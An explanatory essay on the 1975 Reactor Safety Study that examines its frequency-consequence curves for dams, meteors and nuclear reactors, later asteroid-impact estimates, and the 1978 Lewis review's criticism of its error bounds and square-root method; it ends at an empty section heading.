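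Nobody has since produced a failure rate that would settle the second input. The federal inventory now includes more than 90,000 dams, and officials expect that over 15,000 of them would probably kill someone if they failed. Concha Larrauri and Lall, writing for the Global Risk Institute, still describe the probability of a major dam failure as difficult to estimate. Columbia Water Center's *Assessing the risks of dam failure in the United States* argues that the danger has grown because dams are aging, sediment is filling their reservoirs and more people have built downstream. The 50 years without a great American dam disaster are encouraging, but that record mostly comes from when the dams were younger.

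### Blake's calculation of meteor deaths

People had seen the crater in Arizona and the flattened forest in Siberia, but no meteorite had struck a city. Blake therefore estimated how often objects of each size hit the Earth and how many people they would kill, and combined the estimates into a frequency-consequence curve for the whole world. The team kept the curve's shape and divided the frequencies by 16, because the United States has about 6 percent of the world's land.

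A one-in-a-million chance per year that a meteor would kill 1,000 or more Americans thus corresponds to a chance of 16 in a million for the world, or about once in 60,000 years. Dividing by the country's share of the world's land assumes that its population density matched the world average. The United States had about 5 percent of the world's people in 1975, so dividing by its share of population would have given nearly the same answer.

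Dividing by any share is a mistake for the largest objects. An asteroid more than a kilometer across could throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests everywhere, killing Americans wherever it landed. Luis Alvarez and his colleagues didn't publish their theory that an impact had killed the dinosaurs until 1980, so the team can hardly be blamed for leaving this out.

The property curve has an even weaker basis. Blake had not estimated damage, so the team assumed that meteors cause as much damage per death as earthquakes do. But that ratio varies widely in the team's own earthquake table. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake caused about half a million dollars of damage per death, and the 1971 San Fernando earthquake about eight million. For a future Los Angeles earthquake, the federal estimates imply between $150,000 and $500,000 per death.

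In 2013 an asteroid about 20 meters wide broke up over Chelyabinsk, Russia, with effects that did not fit any such ratio. According to Mathias, Wheeler and Dotson, in *A Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk Model*, the shock wave injured over 1,000 people and caused $33 million in damage, but killed nobody.

Engineers were already using Blake's numbers for another purpose. Solomon, Erdmann and Okrent (1975), in *Estimate of the Hazards to A Nuclear Reactor from the Random Impact*, calculated that a meteorite weighing more than a pound would hit a target of 10,000 square feet about four times in a billion years. They estimated that a wave from an ocean impact would destroy a coastal reactor only twice in ten billion years. Two members of the regulator's staff objected that this was probably far too low. In reply, the group tried other assumptions while keeping the impact rates the same. When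 they assumed that all of the meteorite's energy went into the wave, instead of 1 percent, and that a 20-foot wave could destroy the reactor, instead of a 50-foot one, the estimate rose 2,500-fold to five times in ten million years.

### The one-in-a-million figure after 50 years of surveys

Astronomers have since found most of the large asteroids that come near the Earth, and they can estimate how many remain undiscovered from how often their telescopes detect known ones again. Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, a report for NASA, estimated that about 934 are wider than a kilometer and expected one of that size to hit the Earth about every 500,000 years. For objects about 50 meters wide, the smallest that usually get deep enough into the atmosphere to do much harm, they estimated one impact every 1,000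 years.

Blake's impact rates were too high by this standard. A stony asteroid 140 meters across weighs about four million tons, and Blake's figures imply that one at least that heavy would strike about every 3,000 years. Recent estimates mostly range from once in 11,000 years to once in 25,000 years. For an asteroid a kilometer across, Blake's figures give about one impact in 190,000 years, more than twice the rate in the NASA report.

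Yet the curve for deaths is not too high and may well be too low. Recent impact rates allow a rough check of the figure for 1,000 American deaths.

- **Asteroids over a kilometer.** One impact in 500,000 years is two in a million a year. If nearly all of these would kill at least 1,000 Americans through their effects on the climate, they alone amount to twice the study's figure.
- **Asteroids over 140 meters.** Four to nine strike the Earth in every 100,000 years. The United States covers about 2 percent of the Earth's surface, so it should receive between 0.8 and 1.7 in a million years. Some would fall on nearly empty land.
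- **Asteroids of about 50 meters.** One a millennium for the whole Earth means one in about 50,000 years for the United States. If one in 20 of those exploded over enough people to kill 1,000, they would add another one in a million.

Together these come to a few in a million a year. As a long-run frequency, the study's figure was low by a factor of perhaps three to five, which is very good for a calculation from 1968. This is partly luck, because Blake had too many impacts and evidently too few deaths for each one, and these errors partly offset each other. On Blake's figures, an object of a million tons, some 80 or 90 meters across, struck every 1,250 years, but a meteor killed 1,000 people somewhere in the world only once in 60,000 years. No more than about one in 50 of those impacts could therefore have been that deadly. The 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia leveled more than 2,000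 square kilometers of forest, and according to The Planetary Society's *New report explores threat from near-Earth asteroids* (2018), the asteroid was only about 50 meters wide.

The estimate for small objects has also changed. SpaceNews (2002) reported that Doug ReVelle of Los Alamos National Laboratory and his colleagues had recorded meteors exploding in the atmosphere with instruments built to detect secret nuclear tests. They concluded that an event like Tunguska happens about once in 1,000 years, rather than once in 200 to 300 years as scientists had believed.

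Modern damage models are far more detailed than a single curve divided by 16. Mathias, Wheeler and Dotson simulated 30 million impacts with random sizes, densities, speeds, angles and locations. They modeled how each object broke up in the air, estimated the area of severe blast or heat, and used a world population map to count the people living there. The most common result was an area where nobody lived, but the worst cases affected ten times as many people as they would have if the population were spread evenly over the globe. Asteroids up to about 65 meters wide together had a one-in-a-million chance per year of affecting 10,000 or more people anywhere in the world. Some of those people would survive, so the chance of 10,000 deaths would be even lower. This suggests that the smallest asteroids contribute little to the largest death tolls.

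Astronomers can also calculate the path of a known asteroid for the next century or so and rule it out as a danger, which no study can do for a dam or a reactor. The Planetary Society reported in 2018 that NASA believed it had found 95 percent of the asteroids wider than a kilometer, and none of the known objects has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. The danger from the rest is therefore about a twentieth of the long-run rate, or one in ten million a year. Surveys have found roughly half of the objects over 140 meters. For the coming decades, the chance of a meteor killing 1,000 Americans is thus probably close to one in a million a year again, though for reasons unrelated to Blake's calculation.

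A meteor curve can be about right at one point and still give an average death toll that is badly wrong. The study's line falls from one in 100,000 a year at 100 deaths to one in a million at 1,000. If it continues at that slope from 10 deaths to 100,000, the average is about 0.01 American deaths a year. *Ensemble Risk Assessment in Support of the 2016 NEO Science Definition Team* (Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues, 2017) estimated 2,500 casualties a year worldwide before allowing for the asteroid surveys, mostly from rare impacts with global effects. The American share would be about 100, or roughly 10,000 times the old curve's average.

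Nearly all of the difference comes from disasters too large for the 1975 chart. After allowing for the asteroids that surveys would have found by 2023, the same group estimated the remaining risk at 180 casualties a year: 170 from global effects, ten from impacts on land and less than one from waves caused by impacts at sea. The figure for global effects is the least certain because it depends on assumptions about what share of humanity would die in a darkened world.

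### Asteroids beside lightning and influenza

Researchers still compare impacts with everyday dangers. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) compares the chance that an asteroid wider than 140 meters will hit the Earth with car crashes, lightning, influenza and elephant attacks. Six undergraduates did the impact calculation as a semester project. They generated five million simulated asteroids from a model of the real population, followed them for 150 years and found that three hit the Earth. That rate, four impacts per billion asteroid-years, gives 9.1 impacts in 100,000 years for the estimated 22,800 real asteroids of that size.

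To show the uncertainty, Nugent and colleagues calculated the rate for two or four hits instead of three, and got 6 and 12 per 100,000 years. Random variation in a count of three is wider than that. The formulas that Rasmussen's team used for hurricanes give a range of 2.5 to 24 per 100,000 years. Most of the earlier estimates the paper collects, going back to 1941, fall inside this range, though the full set runs from 1 to 50 per 100,000 years. Nugent and colleagues describe the estimates as roughly constant over 80 years, which is fair only if a factor of 50 is considered small.

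At their rate, the chance of an impact during an average lifetime of 71 years is about one in 150. Lightning strikes 277 of the 320 million people in the United States each year, which gives a person a lifetime chance of about one in 16,000. The paper concludes that such an impact is more likely than being struck by lightning. The arithmetic is right, but it compares the chance of an impact anywhere on Earth with the chance that lightning strikes one particular person. Counted the same way as the impact, lightning strikes someone in the United States nearly every day. Nugent and colleagues state this difference and defend the comparison on the ground that an impact anywhere would be a historic event for everyone.

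The comparison is more even when both risks are expressed as a chance of dying. Lightning kills about 28 Americans a year, or one in 12 million. The 2,500 yearly casualties estimated for NASA are one in three million of the world's people, which would make asteroids four times as dangerous as lightning. The 180 casualties that remain after the surveys are one in 42 million, which makes asteroids less than a third as dangerous. Both asteroid figures average long stretches with no deaths and a very rare catastrophe, as did the study's problematic figure of 0.003 deaths a year from reactors. For that reason, Nugent and colleagues avoided an average and charted the chance that an impact would kill a given person as a bar reaching from nobody to everyone.

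The choice of familiar dangers for comparison can itself cause a dispute. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) included a table comparing yearly deaths from asteroids with deaths from other causes, but its steering committee removed a figure of 150,000 deaths a year from climate change. The committee feared that an argument about climate would distract readers, and it considered the number irrelevant to asteroids. According to a dissent in the report, avoiding controversy was no reason to remove data, and climate change was more relevant than anything else in the table, because about half of the expected deaths from asteroids would come from the change in climate after a large impact.

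## The nuclear curve, calculated without any accidents to count

Rasmussen's team estimated the danger from large dams by multiplying three numbers. For reactors, it repeated the same kind of multiplication for thousands of possible accidents. It had no accidents to count, because commercial reactors of the type it studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel.

The Reactor Safety Study analyzed two real plants, each the largest of its type about to start operating. Surry, in Virginia, has pressurized water reactors, which keep their cooling water liquid under high pressure. Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, has boiling water reactors, in which the water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel. The study first estimated how often each plant would release radioactivity and how much would escape, then how many people each release would kill.

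### From a broken pipe to a melted core

Every accident in the calculation begins with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main report puts the chance of a pipe break leaving a hole more than 6 inches wide at one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Holes between half an inch and 2 inches wide are ten times as likely.

The team then drew an event tree, a diagram that splits at each safety system the plant would need, with one branch for the system working and one for it failing. Each path through the tree is a different accident. The team calculated the frequency of a path by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the way.

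A simplified example in the main report follows a large pipe break through four systems: electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and the containment, a thick concrete building around the reactor. Each system either works or fails, which gives 2⁴, or 16, paths. Removing the paths that make no sense leaves seven, because the cooling pumps can't run without power and a molten core would eventually break out of the containment anyway. The Reactor Safety Study also treated doubtful cases of partial success as failures, and any melting as complete melting, which tends to overstate the danger.

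The probability of failure at each branch usually came from a fault tree, which works backward. An analyst starts with the failure of a whole system, lists the faults that could cause it, then the causes of those faults, and stops at pumps, valves and human errors for which there are data. If either of two faults is enough to cause the failure, adding their probabilities gives a close approximation of the probability of failure, and if both are necessary, the analyst multiplies them.

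In the main report's example, the safety systems lose power if the plant loses either the alternating current that drives them or the direct current that controls them. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is 0.002. But the alternating current fails only if both the grid and the plant's diesel generators fail, so those two probabilities multiply.

Reactors had not run long enough to provide failure rates for most parts, so the team also used records from fossil-fueled power stations and chemical plants. The high and low estimates for a part usually differed by a factor of 10 or 100. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to find the uncertainty for each system. Most systems had a chance of failure between one in 10,000 and one in 100.

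### One shared cause in a small event tree

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two systems gives the probability that both fail only if the systems fail independently. In a small event tree with invented numbers, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, and the sprays that wash radioactivity out of the air also fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both systems fail after one pipe break in 10,000.

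Now suppose both systems depend on the same electrical supply, which fails once in 1,000 attempts. Each system still fails once in 100 attempts overall, so testing either one alone would give the same result as before.

| Outcome (illustrative numbers) | Yearly chance with independent failures | Yearly chance with a shared supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks, cooling works | 1 in 1,010 | 1 in 1,010 |
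| Cooling fails, sprays work | 1 in 101,000 | 1 in 112,000 |
| Cooling and sprays both fail | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 925,000 |

The total chance of a core melt is one in 100,000 in both columns, but the shared supply makes the worst outcome almost 11 times as likely. Adding a third system with the same failure rate would reduce the chance that everything fails by a factor of 100 if all three were independent, but by only about 7 percent if all three shared the supply.

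Rasmussen's team found that a failure of this kind was possible at Surry. Two valves in a row separated the main cooling circuit, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from an emergency cooling system built for 600. If one valve stuck open, the operators would not know. If the other then broke, the pressure would burst the emergency system. The reactor would lose its cooling water and part of its emergency cooling at once, and radioactivity would escape through a building outside the containment. The team put the chance of this at four in a million per reactor-year and calculated that testing the valves every month would reduce it by a factor of about 20.

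Another path starts with a loss of power from the grid, which the team expected about once in five years. The backup system that would then supply water to remove the reactor's heat had a 0.00015 chance of failing, nearly four times the usual figure. This was largely because Surry's two reactors shared one of their emergency diesel generators. There was a one in five chance that the grid would still be down after an hour, and about an even chance that power would then come back too late to run the containment's safety systems. In that case the containment had a 0.6 chance of bursting. The whole path has a frequency of

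0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.0000018 per year,

or about two in a million. Not every link between failures was this easy to trace. For damage from earthquakes, the team took a middle value between complete independence and complete dependence.

The trees also showed that small pipe breaks added more to the risk of a core melt than large ones. At Surry, large breaks would cause about three core melts in a million reactor-years and the smallest breaks about 20. The smallest breaks were ten times as likely as large ones, and the emergency cooling for them was not much more reliable. At Peach Bottom, nearly all the risk of a core melt came from events that required the reactor to shut down, followed by a failure either to stop the fission or to remove the remaining heat.

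### Sorting the accidents by how much escapes

The event trees contained about 1,000 paths to a core melt. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the team grouped Surry's accidents into 38 cases and used a computer program to calculate how much radioactivity would escape in each. The team then sorted the results into nine release categories, seven of which involve a core melt. The share of iodine that escapes roughly indicates each category's severity, because iodine is one of the more dangerous substances in the fuel.

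| Surry category | What happens after the core melts | Chance per million reactor-years | Iodine released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steam explosion breaks the vessel and containment | 0.9 | 70% |
| 2 | Containment bursts, removal systems fail | 8 | 70% |
| 3 | Similar, but removal systems partly work | 4 | 20% |
| 4 | Containment not sealed, removal systems fail | 0.5 | 9% |
| 5 | Containment not sealed, removal systems work | 0.7 | 3% |
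| 6 | Core melts into the ground, removal systems fail | 6 | 0.08% |
| 7 | Core melts into the ground, removal systems work | 40 | 0.002% |

The seven rows add up to 60 core melts in a million reactor-years. Two-thirds of them fall in the mildest category, in which the little radioactivity that escaped through the soil would come out hours later. This is the main reason the study predicted so few deaths from most core melts.

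The boundaries between categories were uncertain, so the team moved a tenth of each category's probability into each neighboring category. A tenth of category 2's probability is 0.8 in a million, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.9 in a million for category 1, the most violent accident at Surry. Very little of the category 1 figure therefore comes from steam explosions.

The team expected about 30 core melts in a million reactor-years at Peach Bottom, half as many as at Surry. But Peach Bottom's containment was much smaller than Surry's, and gases from the molten core would probably burst it. About 27 of the 30 melts would release at least 10 percent of the iodine, compared with 13 of the 60 at Surry. The two plants' curves for early deaths still differed by less than their uncertainty, perhaps because most of Peach Bottom's large releases would begin about 30 hours into the accident,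 after some of the radioactivity had decayed.

### Weather, population and evacuation

The team next needed to know where the wind would carry each release and who lived there. It picked 90 starting times from a year of hourly weather records at six typical sites, spread across the seasons and split between day and night. It then used a standard model of how a plume spreads to calculate the concentration of 54 radioactive isotopes at different distances. Census data gave the population in each of 16 wedges around the 68 sites of the first 100 reactors.

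According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the computer worked through 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. The chance of each combination is the product of three probabilities, which again assumes independence, but the assumption seems reasonable here. A violent storm might cause an accident, but the team argued that the turbulent air would also dilute the radioactivity and reduce the harm.

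The chance of an early death rises steeply with the dose. The Reactor Safety Study assumed that 320 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) would kill one in 10,000 people exposed, 510 rads would kill half, and 750 rads would kill nearly all. The number of early deaths therefore depends heavily on whether people close to the plant leave in time.

The model assumed that people living within about 25 miles downwind would evacuate. The team based this assumption on records of evacuations during non-nuclear emergencies, and allowed one hour of warning for Surry's two worst categories. It also recommended making sure that plants had the instruments and communications to give such a warning. The nuclear curve therefore includes the benefit of evacuations that plants might not yet have been able to carry out.

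Other simplifications probably made the estimate too high. For example, the model used a constant wind direction throughout the release, which concentrated the dose on fewer people and made it more likely to be lethal.

### Results for one plant and for 100

The Executive Summary gives the following results for an average plant. The last column divides each one by the chance of a core melt.

| Outcome | Chance per plant per year | Share of core melts |
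|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | all |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | about 1 in 150 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3,300 early deaths, the maximum | about 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 50,000 |

The largest accident is so rare because several unlikely things must happen together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that somewhat less than a tenth of core melts would have the largest release, that the worst weather occurs less than a tenth of the time, and that fewer than one wedge in 100 is densely populated. Multiplying these fractions shows that fewer than one core melt in 10,000 would cause the largest accident, which is less than one chance in 200 million per plant per year. The full calculation gave a chance of about one in a billion.

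An error in the frequency of core melts would move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. If core melts were ten times as common as the team thought, the curve would rise by one step on the logarithmic chart. It would still lie far below the curves for fires and hurricanes, but it would no longer match the curve for meteors.

Before multiplying by 100, the team averaged the curves for the two plants. It gave the pressurized water reactor twice the weight of the boiling water reactor, because there were about twice as many reactors of that type. The weighted average of 60 core melts per million reactor-years for the pressurized water reactor and 30 for the boiling water reactor is 50, or one in 20,000 reactor-years.

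The extension to 100 plants is easier to defend for the consequences than for the accident frequencies, because the population data covered all 68 sites while the frequencies came from only two plants. The accident with the two valves makes up half of Surry's category 2, but other plants may have had different valves or tested them more often. The team acknowledged that designs varied and suggested studying this further. It also warned against using the curve for any particular site, since a plant in an empty area would have a very different curve.

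### The average number of deaths and the risk to one person

The Executive Summary's figure of one chance in five billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, comes from dividing an average of 0.003 early deaths a year by the 15 million people living within 25 miles of the plants. It is an average for that whole area, and people living next to a plant would face a higher risk than people 20 miles away.

One table in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main report lists 0.04 early deaths a year, but the text gives 0.003. Dividing 0.04 by 15 million would give an individual risk of about one in 400 million, but the same row of the table lists one in five billion. Someone probably got 0.04 by multiplying that individual risk by the whole US population of 200 million, since 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 200 million is exactly 0.04. The curve supports the smaller number, because the area under it, estimated from the points for 10, 100,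 1,000 and 3,300 deaths, is about 0.005 deaths a year.

### The dispute over completeness

Engineers had tried to calculate the odds of a reactor disaster before, without success. According to Bartel, a statistician at General Electric proposed a method in 1953 for the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The method broke a disaster down into a chain of small malfunctions and combined their probabilities. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures, partly because its staff had difficulty imagining every path to failure. NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s, but their results were very uncertain, and the agency was backing away from them at about the time the nuclear industry adopted them.

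The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that earlier studies had generally predicted far fewer failures than occurred. It blamed fault trees that included only hardware faults and relied on poor data. Rasmussen's team also accounted for human error, testing, maintenance and common-cause failures, and reported that its estimates for whole systems "closely matched experience data" wherever measured values existed.

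That is good evidence that a fault tree can predict the failure of a single system, but much weaker evidence for the nuclear curve, because measured values exist only for failures common enough to leave a record. Nobody could check the estimates for several systems failing together after a pipe break, where overlooking a common cause would produce the largest error.

The team admitted that it could not prove its list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that a missing accident would change the total much. It argued that it had identified every large source of radioactivity at a plant, that only melting fuel could release much of it, and that engineers had spent 20 years studying how fuel might overheat. To change the total much, a missing accident would have to be about as likely as the worst ones already on the list. For example, the team put the chance of a burst reactor vessel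 at one in 10 million a year, and that estimate would have to be about 100 times too low to matter.

The Reactor Safety Study also pointed to the operating record. Including military reactors, there had been almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, which the study took to suggest that the chance was below one in 1,000 per reactor-year. The usual 95 percent upper limit for a record without events is a little higher, at 3/2,000, or one in 670, which is 30 times the study's calculated chance of a core melt. The record is consistent with the calculation but does little to confirm it, because even if core melts were ten times as common as calculated, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing none in 2,000 reactor-years.

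In March 1975, while the team was revising its draft, an electrical cable fire disabled many of the safety systems at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. In its response to comments on the draft, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that the team had considered such fires but had not calculated their probability. The commission now estimated that fires would cause about one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the rate for all other causes.

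The team replied, correctly, that this fell within the uncertainty of its other estimates. But a fifth of the total is a lot for a cause the draft had not quantified, and the new estimate depended on a single fire. Other corrections had less effect than one might expect. Reviewers' comments led the team to triple the probability of one group of accidents at boiling water reactors, but after it fixed several small errors, the overall chance of a core melt fell slightly, from 6 to 5 in 100,000.

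In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They also considered it "conceptually impossible" for event trees and fault trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. They thought analysts should show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk, and accept that their results will always be open to revision.

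The reviewers did not think the study had shown this for fires, earthquakes or accidents that begin with human error. They also found its treatment of common cause failures inadequate. But some of its errors made the risk look higher. It gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had at Browns Ferry, and it used cautious assumptions from the licensing process throughout. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain the error bounds were too narrow.

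Lewis and colleagues were more confident about the study's ranking of accidents. They complained that the regulator had not done enough with the finding that small pipe breaks, shutdowns and human errors were important. If every probability in the study were too low by the same factor, the ranking could still be useful, but the comparison charts would make nuclear accidents look too rare, because they set the calculated frequency of those accidents directly beside the recorded frequency of fires and hurricanes.

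Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, did not fully share its confidence in the method. In a footnote, he doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience. On the record available to Rasmussen's team, that limit was about one in 670 per reactor-year. At that rate, 100 plants would have a core melt every seven years, while the team had calculated one every 200 years.

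## The Lewis review's case that the error bounds were too narrow

The comparison charts give a narrower error range for reactor accidents that nobody had seen (a factor of 5 in each direction) than for the deadliest disasters on record (a factor of 5 upward and 20 downward).

The two sets of factors measure different things. The factors for recorded disasters are the Poisson factors for a count of one, which cover only chance variation in that count. The factors for reactors came from ranges for the failure rates of parts, which a computer combined into a range for each type of accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main report gives the results for Peach Bottom as a median with 5 percent and 95 percent bounds. The most common release after a core melt has a median frequency of 20 per million reactor-years, with bounds of 5 and 80. The most violent release has a median of 1 per million,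 with bounds of 0.1 and 5.

These ranges look narrow given how wide the ranges were for single parts. Multiplying uncertain numbers widens the range. If three independent probabilities are each uncertain by a factor of 10 either way, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 54. Adding the probabilities of many accidents narrows the range, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. If ten accidents are equally likely and each probability is uncertain by a factor of 10, the total is uncertain by a factor of only about 3. But if the same mistake affects all ten, the total remains uncertain by a factor of 10. A factor of 5 was therefore reasonable only if most of the errors were independent and the team had included all the important ones.

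### The reviewers and their charter

In March 1977 Morris Udall, an Arizona congressman whose committee oversaw nuclear policy, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to convene a group to write a new summary of the study. The commission declined to replace the summary but agreed to an independent review. Under its charter, the review group was to clarify the study's achievements and limitations, assess outside comments and the study team's responses, examine the current state of risk assessment, and advise the commission on whether and how to use it.

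Harold Lewis, the chairman, taught physics at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He had led a 1975 study of reactor safety for the American Physical Society. Two other members of the review group, Robert Budnitz of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and Frank von Hippel of Princeton, had taken part in that study. Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory had directed reactor safety research for the government while Rasmussen's team was at work. Walter Loewenstein headed safety analysis at the Electric Power Research Institute, the electric utilities' research organization. William Rowe ran radiation programs at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Fredrik Zachariasen was a physicist at the California Institute of Technology.

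The group had some ties to the people it was reviewing. Saul Levine, who had run the study from day to day, recruited Lewis for the commission, and the two redrafted the charter and drew up the list of members. Budnitz took a senior post in the commission's research office a month before the group reported. But the list included known critics of the study, and Lewis wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the result. The group's gaps in expertise were probably a greater weakness. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that none of them was a biologist or a specialist in human error, and they relied on outside experts for both subjects.

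### What the group concluded about the bounds

After a year of work, the group described the error bounds as in general "greatly understated" but could not say by how much. In its chapter on statistics, it concluded that a factor of 5 was too small and explained that it had not had time to produce a different number.

The group could not tell whether the estimates were high or low, because it had found errors in both directions and had no way to weigh them against each other. It could still be sure that the bounds were too narrow, because errors of unknown size and direction widen the range around the best guess without moving it. For example, if an estimate is uncertain by a factor of 5, and the analyst has left out two more independent uncertainties of the same size, the correct factor is about 16.

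Lewis explained the finding on television in January 1979, in the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He said Rasmussen's team had "overstepped the state of the art" by seeking more precision than its data and statistical tools allowed, and he thought Rasmussen agreed. Asked whether nuclear power was less safe than people had believed, Lewis said no, but added that people could no longer be as clear about how safe it was.

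### The square-root method

The most criticized calculation estimated the probability that three adjacent control rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail to move into the core, where they stop fission. Based on tests, the chance of a single rod failing was about one in 10,000. The team had no good way to calculate how often one cause would disable all three, so it made two simple models and took a value between their results.

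In the first model the rods fail independently, so the probability is (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². In the second, one rod failure in every 100 comes with the failure of all the others, so the probability is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

This is the geometric mean, the midpoint of the two bounds on a logarithmic scale.

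| Assumption | Chance that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| Rods fail independently | 1 in a trillion |
| One failure in 100 disables them all | 1 in a million |
| Geometric mean of the two, used in the study | 1 in a billion |
| Ordinary average of the two | 1 in 2 million |

The ordinary average, which the group rounded to 10⁻⁶, is 500 times the study's figure. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind." They considered the lower bound absurd because nobody believed the rods were fully independent, and they saw no reason to think the truth lay midway between the two models.

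Calculating the risk for four rods instead of three shows the problem with the lower bound. Assuming independent failures, the lower bound would fall to 10⁻¹⁶ while the upper bound stayed at 10⁻⁶, giving a geometric mean of 10⁻¹¹. This is 100 times smaller than the result for three rods, although a shared fault that disables every rod is just as likely as before. The ordinary average of the two bounds would hardly change.

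The team justified the geometric mean by assuming that the probability had a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. But for that distribution, the geometric mean of two symmetrical bounds is the median, not the average. If the two models mark the 5 percent and 95 percent points, the average is about seven in a million, which is above the team's upper bound. A single number can't sensibly represent a distribution that wide.

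The study team used the same method for earthquakes, which could disable several safety systems at once. The Lewis group found that the team had also made a mistake there, estimating the chance that a pair of systems would fail together without allowing for the number of possible pairs. Ten systems, for example, make 45 pairs.

These errors did not necessarily change the study's main results. The group thought the square-root method had caused more uproar than other problems mainly because it was mathematically well defined, so critics could prove it wrong. The group still faulted the commission's staff for years of "stubborn defense of this indefensible calculation."

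By 1978 the staff had taken the better approach of counting failures of the whole shutdown system. During a test at the Kahl reactor in Germany, all the new relays in the shutdown circuit had stuck because their plastic coating had not cured properly. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years, or about 1.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would last about two weeks on average before anyone found it, so the system would fail about six times in every 100,000 times the reactor needed it. That rate is four to five times the study's estimate.

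The group considered this a far better analysis, but it depends on a single event. Under the study's own Poisson factors, the true rate could be a twentieth of the calculated rate, which would be below the study's estimate. The stuck relays are more useful as an example of what the rod models missed. A badly cured coating would not show up in the failure rate of a single rod, and engineers had found a similar fault at the Monticello plant in Minnesota before it began operating.

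### Thin data, doubtful models and two plants

The shortage of data affected more than control rods. In some cases the study team had derived a distribution from a few data points. Its range for pipe failures covered several powers of ten. Many failure rates came from ordinary industrial equipment, and nobody knew how well they applied to the heat and steam of a reactor accident. The Lewis group accepted the use of such data, since there was often nothing better, but wanted the resulting uncertainty carried through the whole calculation.

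The Lewis review considered expert judgment more reliable when it rested on experience. Lewis and colleagues cited the final odds at a racetrack, which are set by people who have seen thousands of races and match the results remarkably well over the long run. Engineers who had worked with pumps for years might likewise be able to judge how often a pump would fail. The group worried most about events nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of a reactor vessel. It also complained that the study often failed to distinguish judgments from measurements.

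Rasmussen's team had offered a chart of 50 cases as a test of its methods. In each case, the observed failure rate was within a factor of 4 of the predicted one. This seems to support an error factor of about 5, but the Lewis group pointed out that the successful predictions were for simple items such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single component with a known rate.

The analysis of the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry shows how a convenient model can go wrong. Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure relief valves failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The team estimated the chance that those four would have failed sooner, when the reactor was hotter and losing water faster. It assumed that they were equally likely to fail at every moment and had an average life of five and a half hours, which gives a 63 percent chance of an earlier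 failure.

The valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank and stopped working when the tank ran out, so their failure was hardly random. Lewis and colleagues noted that, by the team's reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on one tank of gasoline would have a fair chance of going 500 on the next. The formula puts that chance at about one in seven. The team had calculated a one in 300 chance that the fire would lead to a core melt. Lewis and colleagues declined to say whether this was better or worse than other estimates.

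The group also listed uncertainties that the team had not carried through to the final result. For the control rods, the square-root method reduced a million-to-one range to a single number, which hid the uncertainty. The team had also left out uncertainties in some of the ways the containment might fail and in the effects of radiation on the body.

The charts give the number of deaths an error factor of 4, but errors in two of the study's assumptions could together have exceeded it. The study team assumed that evacuation would come too late in one accident out of three. If evacuation were usually late, early deaths would be about three times as high. The team also assumed that hospitals across the country would give victims careful supportive treatment. With only minimal treatment, deaths would again be about three times as high. Together, the two changes could make deaths up to nine times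 as high, although their effects might overlap. The review group thought supportive treatment was likely but remarked that nobody had planned for it properly.

Finally, the team had applied its results for two plants, Peach Bottom and Surry, to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them. Peach Bottom had an automatic device that stopped certain pumps if the control rods failed, which reduced the calculated chance of a core melt in that situation by a factor of 10. Many other boiling water reactors did not have the device in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978. Surry belonged to a class of reactors with better than usual protection against a failed shutdown.

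A few bad plants can greatly raise the total risk. If 90 of the 100 plants match the study's estimate and the other ten are ten times as dangerous, the total risk is 1.9 times the study's figure, and more than half of it comes from those ten. Even the two plants in the study did not always match their designs. At Surry, engineers later found that the water pressure at the inlets of some safety pumps was lower than the manufacturer specified.

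### Complaints the group considered minor

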